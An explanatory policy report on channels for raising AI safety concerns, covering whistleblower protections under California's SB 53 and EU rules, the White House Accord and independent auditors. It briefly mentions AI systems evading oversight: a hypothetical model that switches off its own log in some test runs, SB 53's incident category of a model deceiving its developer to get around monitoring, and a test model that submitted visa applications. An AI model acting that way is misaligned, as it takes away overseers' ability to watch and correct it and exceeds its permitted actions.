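England's National Health Service put a channel for staff concerns inside each organization. After a scandal over poor care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire, the lawyer Robert Francis reviewed how the service treated staff who raised concerns. In 2015 he recommended that every hospital trust appoint someone to help them, a role now called the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. Guardians listen to staff, take their concerns to managers who can act on them, and check that staff get an answer. The trust employs the guardian, who should be able to go directly to its chief executive and board.

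Guardians handled more than 30,000 cases in 2023–24. About a fifth involved patient safety, and many more were about colleagues' behavior. An AI company that opened a general speak-up channel might also hear more about difficult managers than about model risks. Those complaints could still be useful, because a manager who humiliates staff is likely to hear less bad news of any kind.

In *The implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS acute and mental health trusts in England*, Aled Jones and colleagues (2022) found large differences in how much time and support trusts gave their guardians. Some guardians had to fit the work around another job. A guardian with little time can record concerns but may not be able to follow them up. The study looked at how trusts introduced the role and could not establish whether it made patients safer.

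In July 2025, the government accepted a recommendation to close the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, as part of a wider effort to reduce the number of patient safety bodies. Trusts were to keep their own guardians. The decision was about duplication between national bodies, so it is not evidence that guardians had failed. But it removes an outside source of support for guardians, whose employers may not welcome the concerns they raise.

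### Protection, retaliation and rewards

The best-known evidence on whistleblowers comes from studies of corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases brought to light by someone outside top management. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

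That figure is alarming but probably not typical, because the study left out employees who raised a concern quietly and had a manager fix it. Legal protection mostly helps employees after they have been harmed, since one who wins in court may have spent years without work in her field.

Rewards seem to matter more. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

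Few AI risks involve money that a government could recover and share with a whistleblower. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage. California's SB 53, the law on advanced AI models, offers whistleblowers no reward. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

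Sayidali and colleagues also describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and that doubt may be enough to deter colleagues from speaking up.

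### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 is meant to make retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have punished her even if she hadn't made the report. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from reporting.

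SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if no one has broken the law. The report can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and independent evaluators, so the law would not clearly protect conversations like the ones with METR that featured in OpenAI's three dismissals.

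Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which addresses employees' fear of reporting. Every month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and any action taken, which addresses the belief that reporting is futile. They must also share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but may withhold a report from a director it accuses.

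LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in these protections:

- Contractors and outside evaluators have none, although companies often use them to test models.
- The danger must pass the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- An employee can use the internal channel in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief.
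- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

The evaluator with three odd runs in forty would probably struggle to meet the threshold. A model that switches off its own log is worrying, but she could not honestly say that it threatens 50 lives. She might have a better route if the company published a system card saying its tests had found no sign of the behaviour. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a suspected violation to the attorney general. However, the company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. She would also have to wait until after the launch to use this route.

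The duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days has a similar threshold, because most of the law's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but this does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

From January 2027, the state must publish anonymized yearly summaries of the incident reports and whistleblower reports it has reviewed. These would be the first official counts of such reports. A rise could mean that there is more danger or that people are reporting more openly, as with reports from hospital units.

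Critics and supporters both see the law as incomplete. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. The version that passed requires developers to describe how they use third parties, but not to hire any.

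### Europe's rules and a stalled federal bill

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

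The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to make its first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so, as in California, poor monitoring delays both discovery and the deadline.

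Unlike SB 53, the Code also covers the resources and independence of safety staff. Signatories promise to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and to give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code suggests that 20 working days is adequate for most evaluations. Signatories also promise a healthy risk culture. The Code lists signs of one, including staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that people use, and reports that lead to action. These are close to measures researchers in other industries would want, but a company can choose which signs to rely on and doesn't have to publish the survey results.

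Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, and allows them to go to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But it works through the laws of member countries, so it may do little for an evaluator in San Francisco.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, with no 50-death threshold, and let them complain to the Labor Department. The bill would help with a problem that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised in an open letter in June 2024. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them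 were not illegal. Congress was still considering proposals of this kind in August 2026.

### The White House Accord and outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, deals more with how companies are organized than with protecting individuals. It calls for each company to have controls on its models, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump likened it to a constitution (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

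In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

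The limited evidence on bank risk officers favours an arrangement similar to a committee that hears directly from the safety team. The committee's value will depend on how often it meets and whether it can act on what it hears. The auditors' independence is less certain, because each company hires its own auditors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence could matter. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when they were really above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some factories to a new system. Their auditors were chosen at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their measurements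 repeated by others. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. An AI auditor's work is also much harder to check, because nobody can remeasure a model's danger with a second instrument. AI companies could still pay into a common fund that assigns auditors to them, and a second team could rerun a sample of each auditor's tests, but the Accord includes neither measure.

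The government's AI task force also plans a system for reporting incidents directly to it, which would give it early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems, and its leaders have warned companies against "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders have not proposed requiring reports, and they have not promised companies that report the kind of immunity the FAA gives pilots.

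The table shows where these measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who is covered | Who receives reports | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, reports by staff | Mainly employees who work on critical safety risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal channel | Employees can sue over retaliation |
| SB 53, reports by companies | Developers of the largest models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
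| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice | Companies that sign | AI Office | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
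| White House Accord | Six companies | Board committees | Nothing |

Outsiders may not know which developers SB 53 covers. The law treats a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions, but the law applies even when outsiders can't tell whether a developer meets them.

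### Whistleblowing policies and the case for confidentiality

Employees can judge how safe a channel is only if they know its rules. In July 2025, a coalition of whistleblowing and AI groups began the Publish Your Policies campaign, which asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and data on how well those policies work. Of the six companies it examined, only OpenAI had published its policy, and it did so after public criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not published theirs. No major AI company had published data on outcomes, such as how many reports it received or how many led to changes.

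The campaigners also spoke to current and former employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's channel. One expected subtle consequences for using it, rather than dismissal. People who talk to a whistleblowing group are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so these interviews cannot show how common such fears are.

SB 53 has since required large developers to provide the internal channel and to tell covered staff about their rights, but it does not require them to publish the policy. The Code of Practice mentions publishing the policy on a website as one way to make it available to staff.

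Companies have real reasons to keep some safety information confidential. A report about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker or a competitor, and publicity during an investigation could be unfair to someone who has done nothing wrong. Managers may also share less with safety staff if they expect it to reach the press. SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must generally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

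These reasons against publishing are weaker for the policy itself. A company could publish who receives a report and what happens next without revealing anything about its models. Outcome data are more sensitive because even a count might identify someone in a small company. Giving ranges or combining figures for several years would reduce that risk.

Under the compromise proposed in the 2024 open letter, staff would first use a confidential process if it let them anonymously reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They would be free to go public only where no adequate process existed. This would protect most secrets, but the company and its employees could easily disagree about whether a process was adequate.

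### Which steps the measures reach

The table applies these measures to the five steps between a risk and a published report.

| Measure | Look | Recognise | Record | Escalate | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected internal channel | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidential outside channel, like ASRS | No | Sometimes, through alerts about similar cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, without names |
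| Ban on false statements | No | No | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| Code of Practice's promises on staff, computing power and time | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| Outside auditor | Only if allowed to run tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the findings are public |

Most legal protection covers the escalation of risks. That would help if staff know about many risks and are afraid to mention them, but they cannot use a channel to report risks that nobody had time to find.

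An auditor could recover some of the risks that staff do not escalate. In the invented company with 100 risks, staff looked for 90 but escalated only 28. Suppose an auditor reviewed the stored test records, found a third of the other 62 and took them to the board. About 49 risks would then reach someone who could act on them. If the company still published four in five, the public would learn of about 39 instead of 23. The 10 risks that no one had tested for would remain unknown unless the auditor also ran new tests.

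These measures can also be too slow to affect a launch. SB 53 gives a company a month to send its first update on an internal report and three months to tell its directors. If the evaluator used the channel two days before a launch, the company could follow the law and still release the model long before its directors learned of the three odd runs.
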